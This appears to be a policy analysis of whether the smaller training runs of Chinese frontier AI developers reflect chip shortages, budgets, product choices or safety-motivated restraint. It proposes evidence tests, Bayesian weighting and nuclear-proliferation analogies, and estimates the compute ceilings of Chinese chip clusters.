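# Telling safety-motivated restraint from compute scarcity in Chinese frontier AI

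## Why can smaller Chinese training runs be explained in several ways?

Developers in China train their largest artificial intelligence (AI) models with far less computing power, or compute, than the leading American companies use. Even so, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, among others, publish systems that match what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offered some months before. The most familiar explanation for the small scale of Chinese training is that the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. But a company might also train smaller models because it wants them cheap, because a larger one would not earn back its cost, or because it fears what a larger one could do. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside the company.

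### Training runs, compute and chips

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to a text. The parameters start out random. In a training run, which lasts weeks or months, a cluster of specialised chips compares the model's predictions with a huge body of data and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. They commonly estimate this by multiplying the number of parameters in use by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and then by six. Training a larger model, or training on more data, therefore takes more chips or more time.

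Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, writes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the main lesson of the past decade is that more compute has tended to give more capable models. The final training run is only part of the reason. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, many of which test whether a new method still works at large scale, and they need the same chips for inference (running finished models to answer users). A company with few chips has to ration compute across all three.

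US export controls restrict this supply by requiring a licence to export advanced chips, or the tools for making them, to China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the controls target AI more than the chip industry itself, holding down China's compute while American industrial policy expands America's. Chinese companies can still get compute. They have bought weaker chips that Nvidia designed for their market, and they also use Huawei's chips, rented foreign capacity and smuggled hardware.

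### The gap in late 2026

Researchers often measure the gap between two countries' models by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method on December 3, 2026 to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day each day since. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so on this measure Chinese models trail only the best closed American models. Raschka counted only public models, and a company may have reached a given score privately long before releasing a model.

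Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. It put the average lag for open-weight models from any country at four months in early 2026. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret questions, as one would expect if some developers tune their models to the public ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance difference of around 3 percent, but a few percent on a test score can correspond to months of work. A fair reading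 of these estimates is a lag of three to nine months.

The gap in training compute is much wider, and less certain, because few companies publish the figures. Epoch AI's estimates for several models of 2025, with GPT-4 for comparison, are these:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in estimate | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
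| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145 |

By these estimates, GPT-5 used about four times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, and Grok 4 used about 33 times as much. Qwen3-Max used less than GPT-4 had two and a half years earlier. The table also shows that compute and capability are only loosely related across companies. Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only two points higher. The relationship is closer within a single company using one set of methods.

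A difference in total compute supply underlies the difference between individual runs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Other recent estimates are as high as nine to one.

### Four explanations

The first explanation is that Chinese developers have too few chips. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories work with ten to a hundred times as much compute. But a national shortage does not by itself make every run small. CSIS, projecting chip numbers to the end of 2025, argued that China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, which was then the scale of the largest American training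 runs. If so, China had enough chips for a run of that size, but nobody had gathered them in one place to train one model. The relevant shortage is therefore the one each company faces after it has set aside compute for experiments and for serving users.

A second possibility is that these companies prefer efficiency, and may care less about record scores than about a cheap model that is good enough for most customers. Epoch AI also suggests that Chinese laboratories could be aiming for a different balance of capability and cost. Efficiency can come from better algorithms, from copying published ideas, or from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts pointed to other sources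 of efficiency as well. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

Efficient methods explain how a small run can yield a good model, but not why the run was small. A company with better methods and plenty of chips could apply those methods to a larger run and get an even better model. Explaining the run's size therefore also requires assuming that the company did not want the better model enough to pay for it.

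The third explanation is money. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes the limits on Chinese laboratories to both export controls and scarce capital, noting that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Expected returns matter as much as available cash. American laboratories earn far more revenue, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run course of open models as an economic question, in which revenue funds the next round of investment.

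AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives two figures that can be used to roughly separate the effect of export controls from that of smaller budgets. Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. If American buyers paid the lower price, their money bought about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6). Without the controls, the same budgets would still leave a fourfold gap. Budgets would therefore be the larger factor if they were independent of the controls, but they probably are not, because a company that cannot legally buy the best chips has less reason to raise the money for them.

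The fourth explanation is caution. A developer could train a larger model but decides against it because of the harm the model might do. More compute can increase dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, and some researchers fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Limiting the compute used in a training run is a direct way to limit the resulting model's capabilities. American executives have proposed something similar for their own industry. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines "pacing" as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it. A Chinese company could do this without announcing it. However, caution is a weaker explanation for a company that trails by several months, because such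 a company is mostly building what others have already released, and the unknown dangers lie in more advanced models.

### Why the size of a run cannot settle the matter

All four explanations predict smaller runs, so the observation that runs are smaller gives little reason to favour one of them. It helps to think of a company's largest run, C, as the lowest of four ceilings:

C = min(C_chips, C_money, C_wanted, C_safe)

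C_chips is the largest training run that the company's chips allow, and C_money is the largest whose cost it can pay and expects to recoup. C_wanted is the size it considers sufficient for its planned product, and C_safe is the size beyond which it would stop for fear of harm. The lowest of these four ceilings is the binding limit, the one whose removal would change the size of the run.

Suppose a company has enough chips for a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its budget and product plans would allow 10²⁶, and its managers would refuse to exceed 2 × 10²⁶ on safety grounds. It trains at 5 × 10²⁵. The managers' caution is real, but it does not yet affect the size of the run. Another company has chips for a run ten times as large but chooses to stop at 5 × 10²⁵. An outsider who knows only the size of the two runs can't tell the companies apart. If both got twice as many chips, the first would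 double its run, while the second would keep its run the same size.

The formula is a simplification because the ceilings affect each other. Export controls raise the price of compute, so a given budget buys less. Scarcity also shapes which research engineers prefer. Epoch AI observes that a shortage of compute pushes laboratories towards risky ideas that save a lot of it, and engineers who have worked that way for years may continue when chips are plentiful. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites both industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities as reasons Chinese developers compete on things other than raw capability. A mixture of causes is therefore more likely than a single one, and the mixture can differ between a start-up and a company of Alibaba's size.

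### Where a developer can hold back, and who decides

A developer can exercise restraint at three points. It can decline to train a model, or cap or halt the run. It can train the model but not offer it as a service, or offer it only to selected customers. Or it can sell access to the model and keep the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes this last difference between Claude or GPT, which customers reach only through the company's own servers, and Kimi or DeepSeek, whose weights anyone may download and run. Keeping the weights lets a company withdraw a service that turns out to be dangerous, whereas it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

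Most of the evidence for Chinese caution concerns services and weights, so it does not establish caution in training. A company that publishes no model above a certain level may have trained none, or may be keeping a stronger one private. A comparison of public models, such as Raschka's, cannot distinguish between the two. Commercial motives also influence release decisions. Baidu opened the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with open models, and Alibaba has since shown signs of moving towards closed releases, according to Epoch AI. Both steps can be explained without a safety motive.

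It also matters whether the company or the state imposes the restraint. A company's own caution can end when its management changes or a rival succeeds, whereas a rule from Beijing binds every domestic developer at once, and the government can promise it to another government. But the state can also hold companies back for reasons unrelated to safety. CSIS expected Beijing to concentrate chips so that at least one laboratory could keep up with the Americans. Such a policy would leave the other laboratories with fewer chips, which they would experience as scarcity even though a government decision had caused it.

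### Why the answer matters

If chips are the binding limit, looser export controls, more smuggling or better Chinese chip factories will lead to larger training runs. This could happen quickly because China has ample electricity to run the chips, an advantage that TIME expects to become important once chip supply improves. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about the period after that. Restraint based on caution would continue even if more chips became available, as would restraint based on a lack of money, at least until revenue grew.

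The case for export controls depends on which explanation is correct. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, argues for tighter controls partly because it believes a large American lead would help safety talks with Chinese experts. This argument works only if a lack of chips is what holds those labs back. If money or caution limits them more than chips do, tighter controls would change little until chips became the main limit.

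The same uncertainty affects the hope that the two countries might slow down together. Parrack argues that the United States can pace its own research because it has about nine times China's compute, and counts a failure of export controls among the main objections. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), holds that an American slowdown requires matching restraint from China, and the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges both governments to work out a shared definition of urgent safety concerns. A Chinese promise to stay below some level of training compute would require no sacrifice from Beijing until Chinese companies had enough chips to reach that level, and only then could others judge what the promise was worth. If some Chinese developers are already stopping short of what their chips allow,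 an agreement would have supporters inside China from the start, and American negotiators who attributed all smaller training runs to scarcity would overlook them.

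## What evidence would tell caution from a shortage of chips?

To find such developers, an observer needs evidence other than the size of their training runs. A simple model of what determines that size helps identify that evidence.

### A model with three limits

The four ceilings on a training run reduce to three if budgets and product plans count as one, since both determine how large a run is worth paying for. The largest run, R, is then:

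R = min(K, V, S)

K is the largest run the developer has enough chips for, V is the largest it considers worth the cost, and S is the largest it considers safe.

A developer with K = 10²⁶ FLOP, V = 5 × 10²⁶ and S = 10²⁷ trains at 10²⁶ because its chips run out first. If a new cluster raises K fiftyfold, to 5 × 10²⁷, the run grows only to 5 × 10²⁶, the point at which a larger one stops being worth the money. The safety limit affected neither run, so an outsider who saw both could not tell where it lies. The limit would matter only if larger runs also became more valuable. If V rose to 2 × 10²⁷, the developer would stop at 10²⁷ even though it had the chips for a larger run and that run would be worth the money.

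An observed run therefore shows only that S is at least as large as R. Each larger run raises this lower bound, but the runs give no upper bound as long as chips or money stop the developer first. A company with no safety limit would have trained the same two models.

Statisticians face this problem when they study causes of death. Each person dies of one cause, and the data do not show the age at which another cause would have killed them. Lo and Wilke explain that the distribution of those unseen ages cannot be worked out from such data alone. Statisticians at least know what each person died of, but the size of a training run alone does not show which limit stopped it.

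Statisticians can recover the hidden quantities by using additional variables that influence the risks, under conditions given in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989). For training runs, the obvious candidate is a change in chip supply that doesn't affect the developer's customers, finances or views on safety. Export controls only partly meet this condition. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that they also made AI development in China costlier and less certain, so they probably lowered V along with K.

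### Caution as delay

In the model, a cautious developer stops increasing its training runs at a certain size. But such a developer might instead carry out every run its chips allow, after first spending months testing the previous system. If its chip capacity triples every year and it waits six months before using new capacity, its largest run at any time is about 58% (1/√3) of the size its chips allow. Estimates of Chinese training compute are too rough for an outsider to notice a shortfall of that size. The delay would slow the growth of the developer's runs only if the delay itself got longer over time.

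A long pause is easier to detect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would stop frontier development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Because compute would keep growing during the pause, a country that secretly broke the agreement would reach the frozen frontier sooner. The same growth would widen the gap between what each country could train and what it had trained. If compute tripled every year, as assumed above, it would be 243 times larger after five years, a difference far too large to explain by errors in counting chips.

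Shortages also cause delays, since a developer may wait months for chips to arrive. But a developer waiting for hardware has no chips to spare, while one waiting for safety tests has spare chips or has moved them to other work.

The model also simplifies by measuring the safety limit S in FLOP, although people fear what an AI system can do. Better methods get more capability out of the same compute, so a developer with that fear would have to lower S as its methods improved. A developer that trails the leaders may never have set a limit, in which case it has yet to decide on S.

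### Five tests

Five kinds of observation can help to identify the lowest limit. The table gives what one would expect to see in each case.

| Observation | If chips are the lowest limit | If value is the lowest limit | If safety is the lowest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer gets more chips | Its largest run grows | No change, unless compute also gets cheaper | No change |
| The developer loses chips | Its largest run shrinks | No change until K falls below V | No change until K falls below S |
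| Chips suitable for a larger run stand idle or do less valuable work | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| The developer gives up a dangerous capability at a cost | No reason to expect it | Expected only if customers or regulators reward it | More likely |
| The developer holds back a finished model | Possible for a service, which needs chips, but not for weights | Expected if exclusive control earns more | More likely |

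A developer short of chips should train a larger model once it gets more and has had time to build the cluster and prepare the run. If it doesn't, something else is holding it back, which could as easily be a lack of money as caution. This test works only if the new chips raised K. Chips designed for inference add little to K, as do chips scattered across sites without fast connections, and a company that struggles to serve its customers may use all the new chips to serve them.

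*Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder, 2019) describes a similar test for states. It models a declining power that withdraws from a region and so stops constraining a rising one there. A hostile rising state would then probably try to change the regional order, so continued cooperation becomes a more credible sign of good intentions. Looser export controls would test Chinese developers in much the same way, but would shrink the American lead. Yoder found that withdrawal reveals the most when a state does it early, from a position of strength. A small early loosening of chip controls, however, might reveal nothing about caution. In the example above, even a fiftyfold increase in K left S hidden because V came first.

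**Fewer chips.** If a developer loses half its chips and its largest run halves, chips are clearly the binding limit now, but there could still be a safety limit above them. In the example, the first run of 10²⁶ FLOP had already shown that S was at least 10²⁶. Cutting K to 5 × 10²⁵ produces a smaller run, which shows only that S is at least 5 × 10²⁵ and so adds no information about S. Tighter controls can thus provide good evidence of scarcity but no evidence against caution.

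If a developer's chip supply were cut and its largest training run stayed the same size, that would suggest it had been using less compute for such runs than its chips allowed. But the company might have protected the run by cutting experiments or slowing its service to customers, so an observer would need to know how it divided its compute before and after the cut.

Development economists have a method for finding what holds back a country's growth, which Lippolis (2022) reviews in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*. A constraint is probably holding growth back if people would pay a lot to relax it, if changes in it produce large changes in growth, if people try to get around it, and if those who depend on it least do best. For chips, the signs would be high black-market prices, larger training runs after new deliveries, smuggling or renting abroad, and better results for developers that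 need little compute. Most of these signs point to a general shortage of chips, which may not be what limits a company's largest training run. For example, a company that would never train a larger model may still pay a high price for chips to serve its users.

**Idle chips.** Spare capacity is direct evidence that K is larger than R if the chips could have worked together on a single run. A half-empty data centre may lack customers, power, working software or a fast enough network. Even if the capacity was usable, the developer may have seen no profit in a larger run. To conclude that safety was the lowest limit, an observer has to establish that the chips were available and that the larger run was worth its cost. The best evidence that it was worth its cost would be a run that the company had planned and funded, then cancelled after a safety review.

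A developer might remove material on cyberattacks or pathogens from its training data, knowing that the model will do worse on tasks some customers would pay for. A shortage of chips gives it no reason to do this, because the removal saves almost no compute and sorting the data uses some. The developer might instead be following the law or trying to avoid scandal, so the removal is stronger evidence of caution if competitors under the same rules do not do it.

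A shortage of training compute cannot explain why a developer withholds a finished model, because that compute has already been used. A shortage of inference chips can explain why the developer doesn't offer the model as a service, but not why it keeps the weights private, since publishing them takes almost no compute. Developers usually keep weights private for commercial reasons, however, so the clearest sign of caution would be a developer that withheld both the service and the weights while it had the capacity to serve the model and customers willing to pay.

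These last two tests can show that a developer acts on safety concerns. Only the tests on chip supply and idle capacity directly concern the size of its training run, and they must be combined with evidence about value.

### How far each kind of evidence should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between strong and weak evidence exact. Call a developer "cautious" if there is some size of run beyond which it would stop for fear of harm, even if it had the chips and the money. Then:

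odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the developer is cautious ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that a developer is cautious. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

| Evidence | Probability if cautious | Probability if not cautious | Ratio | Probability of caution afterwards |
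|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small training run while chips are scarce | 95% | 95% | 1.0 | 20% |
| A public statement of concern | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
| A costly safety act that the law requires of everyone | 95% | 90% | 1.1 | 21% |
| A costly safety act that nobody requires and that saves no compute | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 60% |
| No such voluntary act | 70% | 95% | 0.7 | 16% |

The small run does not change the odds that the developer is cautious, because a shortage forces cautious and incautious developers alike to train small models. A voluntary act raises those odds a lot, because incautious developers perform it much more rarely than cautious ones do. Its absence lowers them only slightly, because most cautious developers in this example never perform it.

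If chips and money were plentiful, the first row would change, and a small run could go from worthless to valuable as evidence. Its probability might then be 50% for a cautious developer and 10% for any other, so observing one would raise the probability of caution from 20% to 56%.

An observer using such numbers can easily count related evidence twice. If a single government order leads a company both to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to delay their release, multiplying the two ratios overstates the evidence. Another easy mistake is to treat the probability that a developer is cautious as the probability that caution made its run small. If there is a 60% chance that the developer has a safety limit, and a 10% chance that such a limit would be below what its chips and budget allow, there is a 6% chance that caution determined the size of the run.

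### Costly signals and cheap talk

Theory about how governments judge one another's intentions from behaviour explains why the ratios in the table differ so much. In 1970, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a deceiver can send as easily as an honest actor, from indices, which are behaviour that observers believe is closely tied to an actor's capabilities or intentions. A very large training run is a good index of capability, since nobody can carry one out without the compute. But a developer with plenty of chips can also train a small model, so a small run is a poor index of either capability or intention.

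Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a signal is credible only if sending it would hurt a dishonest sender, though it need not hurt an honest one. A Chinese developer's promise never to train above 10²⁷ FLOP would fail this test while its chips allowed only 10²⁶. A rival with the same chips but no safety concerns would give up nothing by making the same promise, and might make it to win goodwill or a looser export licence.

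Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their words more credible. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for instance by making a promise that voters would punish them for breaking. A developer sinks costs when it delays a profitable model for months of testing, and ties its hands when it signs a contract with a heavy penalty for training runs above a stated size. Such a penalty could turn the promise to stay below 10²⁷ FLOP into a signal, even while chips are scarce, if breaking the promise later would cost more than the larger model was worth.

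It is harder to tie one's hands with a promise of restraint than with a threat. Yoder notes that domestic audiences tend to value toughness and may not punish a leader for abandoning a concession to a rival. Chinese customers and investors would similarly have little reason to punish a developer for training a better model than it had promised. Yoder also notes that many signals of good intentions require large sacrifices from honest senders, who may therefore not send them. A cautious developer that already trails its competitors can hardly afford to give up revenue to prove its caution. For this reason, cautious developers in the example had only a 30% chance of performing the costly act, and its absence is only weak evidence against caution.

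Observers may also misread the motive for a costly act. Yoder describes how hard it is to infer which issue motivates a state's behaviour. A Chinese company that withholds a model may fear that the model could help someone build a weapon, or that it will answer political questions in ways the authorities dislike. Both reasons may cost the company the same revenue, but only the first is safety-motivated restraint as used here. Observers can check whether the restriction fits the danger. A company worried about pathogens would restrict biological knowledge in every language, including for foreign users with no interest in Chinese politics.

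The hardest problem is that circumstances change. Yoder argues that a rising state's cooperation while it is weak may be a poor guide to its behaviour once it is strong, because even a state with hostile aims has reason to cooperate while others can still hold it back. In the early 2000s, for example, China's cooperation did little to reassure American observers, who knew that it might behave differently as it grew more powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI, although its subject is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper identifies two difficulties. A sacrifice that is large today may be trivial next to the gains from a much more powerful system, and the people in charge, or their aims, may change.

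A Chinese developer's management may change, and even the same managers might give up a modest amount of revenue for safety now but behave differently when a larger training run could put the company ahead of every competitor. Its past acts are therefore better evidence of how it would behave with somewhat more compute than with a hundred times more.

Who sends the signal also matters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may have different motives from their governments. A sacrifice by Alibaba or DeepSeek is therefore evidence about that company, but only weak evidence about what Beijing would accept or impose.

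### When either cause would have been enough

Sometimes the two limits coincide. If chips and safety would each stop a developer at 10²⁶ FLOP, and V is 5 × 10²⁶, then neither doubling its chips nor removing the safety limit would change the outcome, because the other limit would still stop it at 10²⁶. Neither limit is binding on its own, but together they determine the result, which philosophers call overdetermined.

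Exact ties must be rare, but near ties could mislead an observer just as badly. If S were 1.2 × 10²⁶, doubling the developer's chips would enlarge its run by only 20%. An outsider might attribute the small increase to unreliable chips or a tight budget, and could not discover the mistake from the run itself. Growth diagnostics has the same weakness. Lippolis reports the objection that it cannot deal with cases where both supply and demand for something are lacking, and adds that probably no method can predict which constraints will bind later.

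A developer in this position may not know the answer itself. Its managers have never had to choose between their safety limit and a larger model they could train. They may sincerely believe they would stop, but find the decision much harder once the chips arrive. They also have reasons to emphasize one cause over the other. They lose nothing by saying they declined a run on principle when they lacked the chips for it, while a company that is really cautious may prefer to blame the chip shortage when it talks to investors or to officials who want faster progress.

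For most policy decisions, it is useful to know what would limit the next training run if chips became easier to get. An observer could look for plans from before the shortage, or for internal company rules that specify in advance which test results would stop a run. A dated rule of this kind is better evidence of caution than an explanation managers give afterwards, particularly if the company has already given something up to follow it.

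### States that could not build the bomb and states that chose not to

The closest historical parallel is the spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientists Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr argued that a state acts only when it has both the opportunity and the willingness. If it does not act, at least one is missing, but observers cannot tell which from its inaction alone. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) builds a theory of proliferation on this pair. A state is willing to build the bomb if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally. It has the opportunity if its own forces or an ally's protection can deter others from attacking before the bomb is ready. On this account, a state may lack nuclear weapons because it is safe or protected and does not want them, or because it is weak and unprotected and cannot get them.

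Opportunity in this theory depends on more than technical ability, which points to a motive for restraint that the three-limit model leaves out, fear of a rival's reaction. A Chinese developer might have the chips and money for a very large training run but avoid it because Washington would respond with tighter controls. This restraint would look like caution in every test based on chip supply, but it would end as soon as the threat of tighter controls did.

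Nuclear history also gives reason to doubt that everyone who can do something will do it. *States' motivations to acquire or forgo nuclear weapons* notes that forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons have usually been too high. Only nine states have them, and most of the others that ran weapons programmes eventually abandoned them. An observer would repeat the forecasters' mistake by putting the probability of Chinese caution near zero because any company would train the largest model it could.

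Restraint reveals more about motive when the actor was clearly able to go ahead. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, so inability cannot explain why it has none. Similarly, a shortage of training compute cannot explain why a company withholds a model it has already trained. Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment but never got a programme working, and it renounced nuclear weapons in 2003 while seeking relief from its isolation. Its decision is much weaker evidence that it no longer wanted the weapons, because the programme might have failed anyway. Most Chinese developers are closer to Libya's position, because a chip shortage alone could explain the size of their largest training runs.

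The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, however. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while training runs come in every size, and a developer that declines the largest one still trains something. Companies buy AI chips for ordinary business, so a large stock of them is weaker evidence of intentions than a stock of highly enriched uranium. States that gave up the bomb mostly did so because of alliances, threats, costs or their international standing, and seldom because they feared losing control of their own weapon. Their history shows that capable actors often hold back, but it is of little use in estimating how often a company would do so because it feared its own product.

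## How large a model can Chinese developers train with the chips they have?

To judge whether a developer is holding back, an observer must first estimate K, the largest training run its chips allow. Two short formulas give a rough estimate, but their inputs are hard to find because Chinese developers seldom say how many chips they have, and chips never reach their advertised speed in practice.

### Compute needed and compute available

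The first formula is the usual estimate of a run's size:

compute needed ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters, the active ones, for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Estimating their training compute from total parameters would therefore greatly overstate it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, about two to predict the token and about four to work out how to correct the error.

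The compute that a cluster can supply is:

compute available = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second the manufacturer advertises. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that goes into useful training. Chips lose the rest to breakdowns and to waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a good check because DeepSeek published the numbers for both formulas. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. It performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the chips could have supplied 9.9 ×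 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. DeepSeek's utilisation was therefore about 33%. It did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the chip is twice as fast, and measured against that speed its utilisation was only 17%.

### A cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips

Suppose a developer has 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and uses all of them for one run of 90 days. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate the 910C at 0.76 of an H100, which comes to about 750 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If utilisation is 30%, slightly below DeepSeek's, the ceiling is:

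50,000 × 7.5 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 27 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. It is a third more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, but less than a fifth of its estimate for Grok 4. With 35 trillion tokens, the developer could train a model with about 415 billion active parameters.

On June 30, 2026, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) describes it as the largest model yet to complete its full training on Chinese-made chips. According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the technical description published with the weights, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The first formula puts its training compute at about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times that of DeepSeek-V3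 and about a ninth of the ceiling just calculated.

Meituan appears to have used a larger share of its chips' capacity than an estimate based on 30% utilisation would imply. The same description puts the LongCat-2.0 run at "millions of accelerator-days" (an accelerator is an AI chip). At 30% utilisation on 910C chips, the run should have needed only about half a million. Fifty thousand chips running for 90 days provide 4.5 million accelerator-days. If "millions" means at least two million, each accelerator contributed at most 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, and at that rate 50,000 of them would supply no more than 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. LongCat-2.0 used almost half of that, or all of it if the run took 4.5 million accelerator-days.

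This lower ceiling doesn't depend on knowing which chip Meituan used. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* points out that Meituan never named the chip and outsiders inferred it was the 910C from technical clues such as its memory. If they are right, Meituan's utilisation was below 8%, or below 16% if it counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a 910C as a separate accelerator. Sources also disagree about the number of chips. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attributes the figure of 50,000 to a company statement, while XYZ Labs found no official count. The run's compute is therefore fairly well established, but the cluster's size and speed are not.

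The two ceilings differ by a factor of almost four, which is enough to change whether Meituan appears to have held back. It might seem to have stopped far short of its limit if the chips' speed is taken from a data sheet, but it came fairly close to the limit implied by the speed it apparently achieved.

### Why chips fall short of their rated speed

A large training run splits the model and its data across tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. According to Epoch AI, the chips' arithmetic units are idle until data arrives, so faster links can increase the available compute without adding chips. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack, where each can exchange data with the others at 900 gigabytes per second, but data leaving the rack moves at only 100 gigabytes per second. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips at 400 gigabytes per second. A cluster of 50,000 chips would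 need about 130 of these systems, joined by a separate, slower network.

Huawei plans to join up to 8,192 chips in its next system. It cannot give that many chips full-speed access to one another, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a system. Data passing between distant chips must share links that may be congested. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but Huawei does not publish measurements of how well this one performs when a training job uses all of it.

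Software causes further losses. Huawei's CANN, the layer of programs through which developers control its chips, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Meituan, by contrast, reported no unrecoverable failures in training LongCat-2.0. Chinese chips can therefore now complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, although apparently at far below their potential speed. Utilisation should improve as more developers use the chips and report problems, which would raise K even if the supply of chips stayed the same.

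Researchers usually compare chips in H100-equivalents, which don't account for these losses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed at 8-bit precision divided by that of an H100. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore have very different values of K.

### From the national stock to a single site

Official figures for China's total AI capacity overstate what one developer could use for a training run, because they combine chips of different ages, owners and locations. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data from a Chinese industry conference that put the total at 788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equal on paper to about 800,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation, that capacity could carry out 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than three times the estimate for Grok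 4.

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to China. The estimate rests mainly on customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on this work from October, puts the American share at 78% in the first half of the year. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips, so its average chip was roughly half as powerful as the world average. Customs records are less reliable for chips smuggled through other countries, and they show little about how many chips any one company controls.

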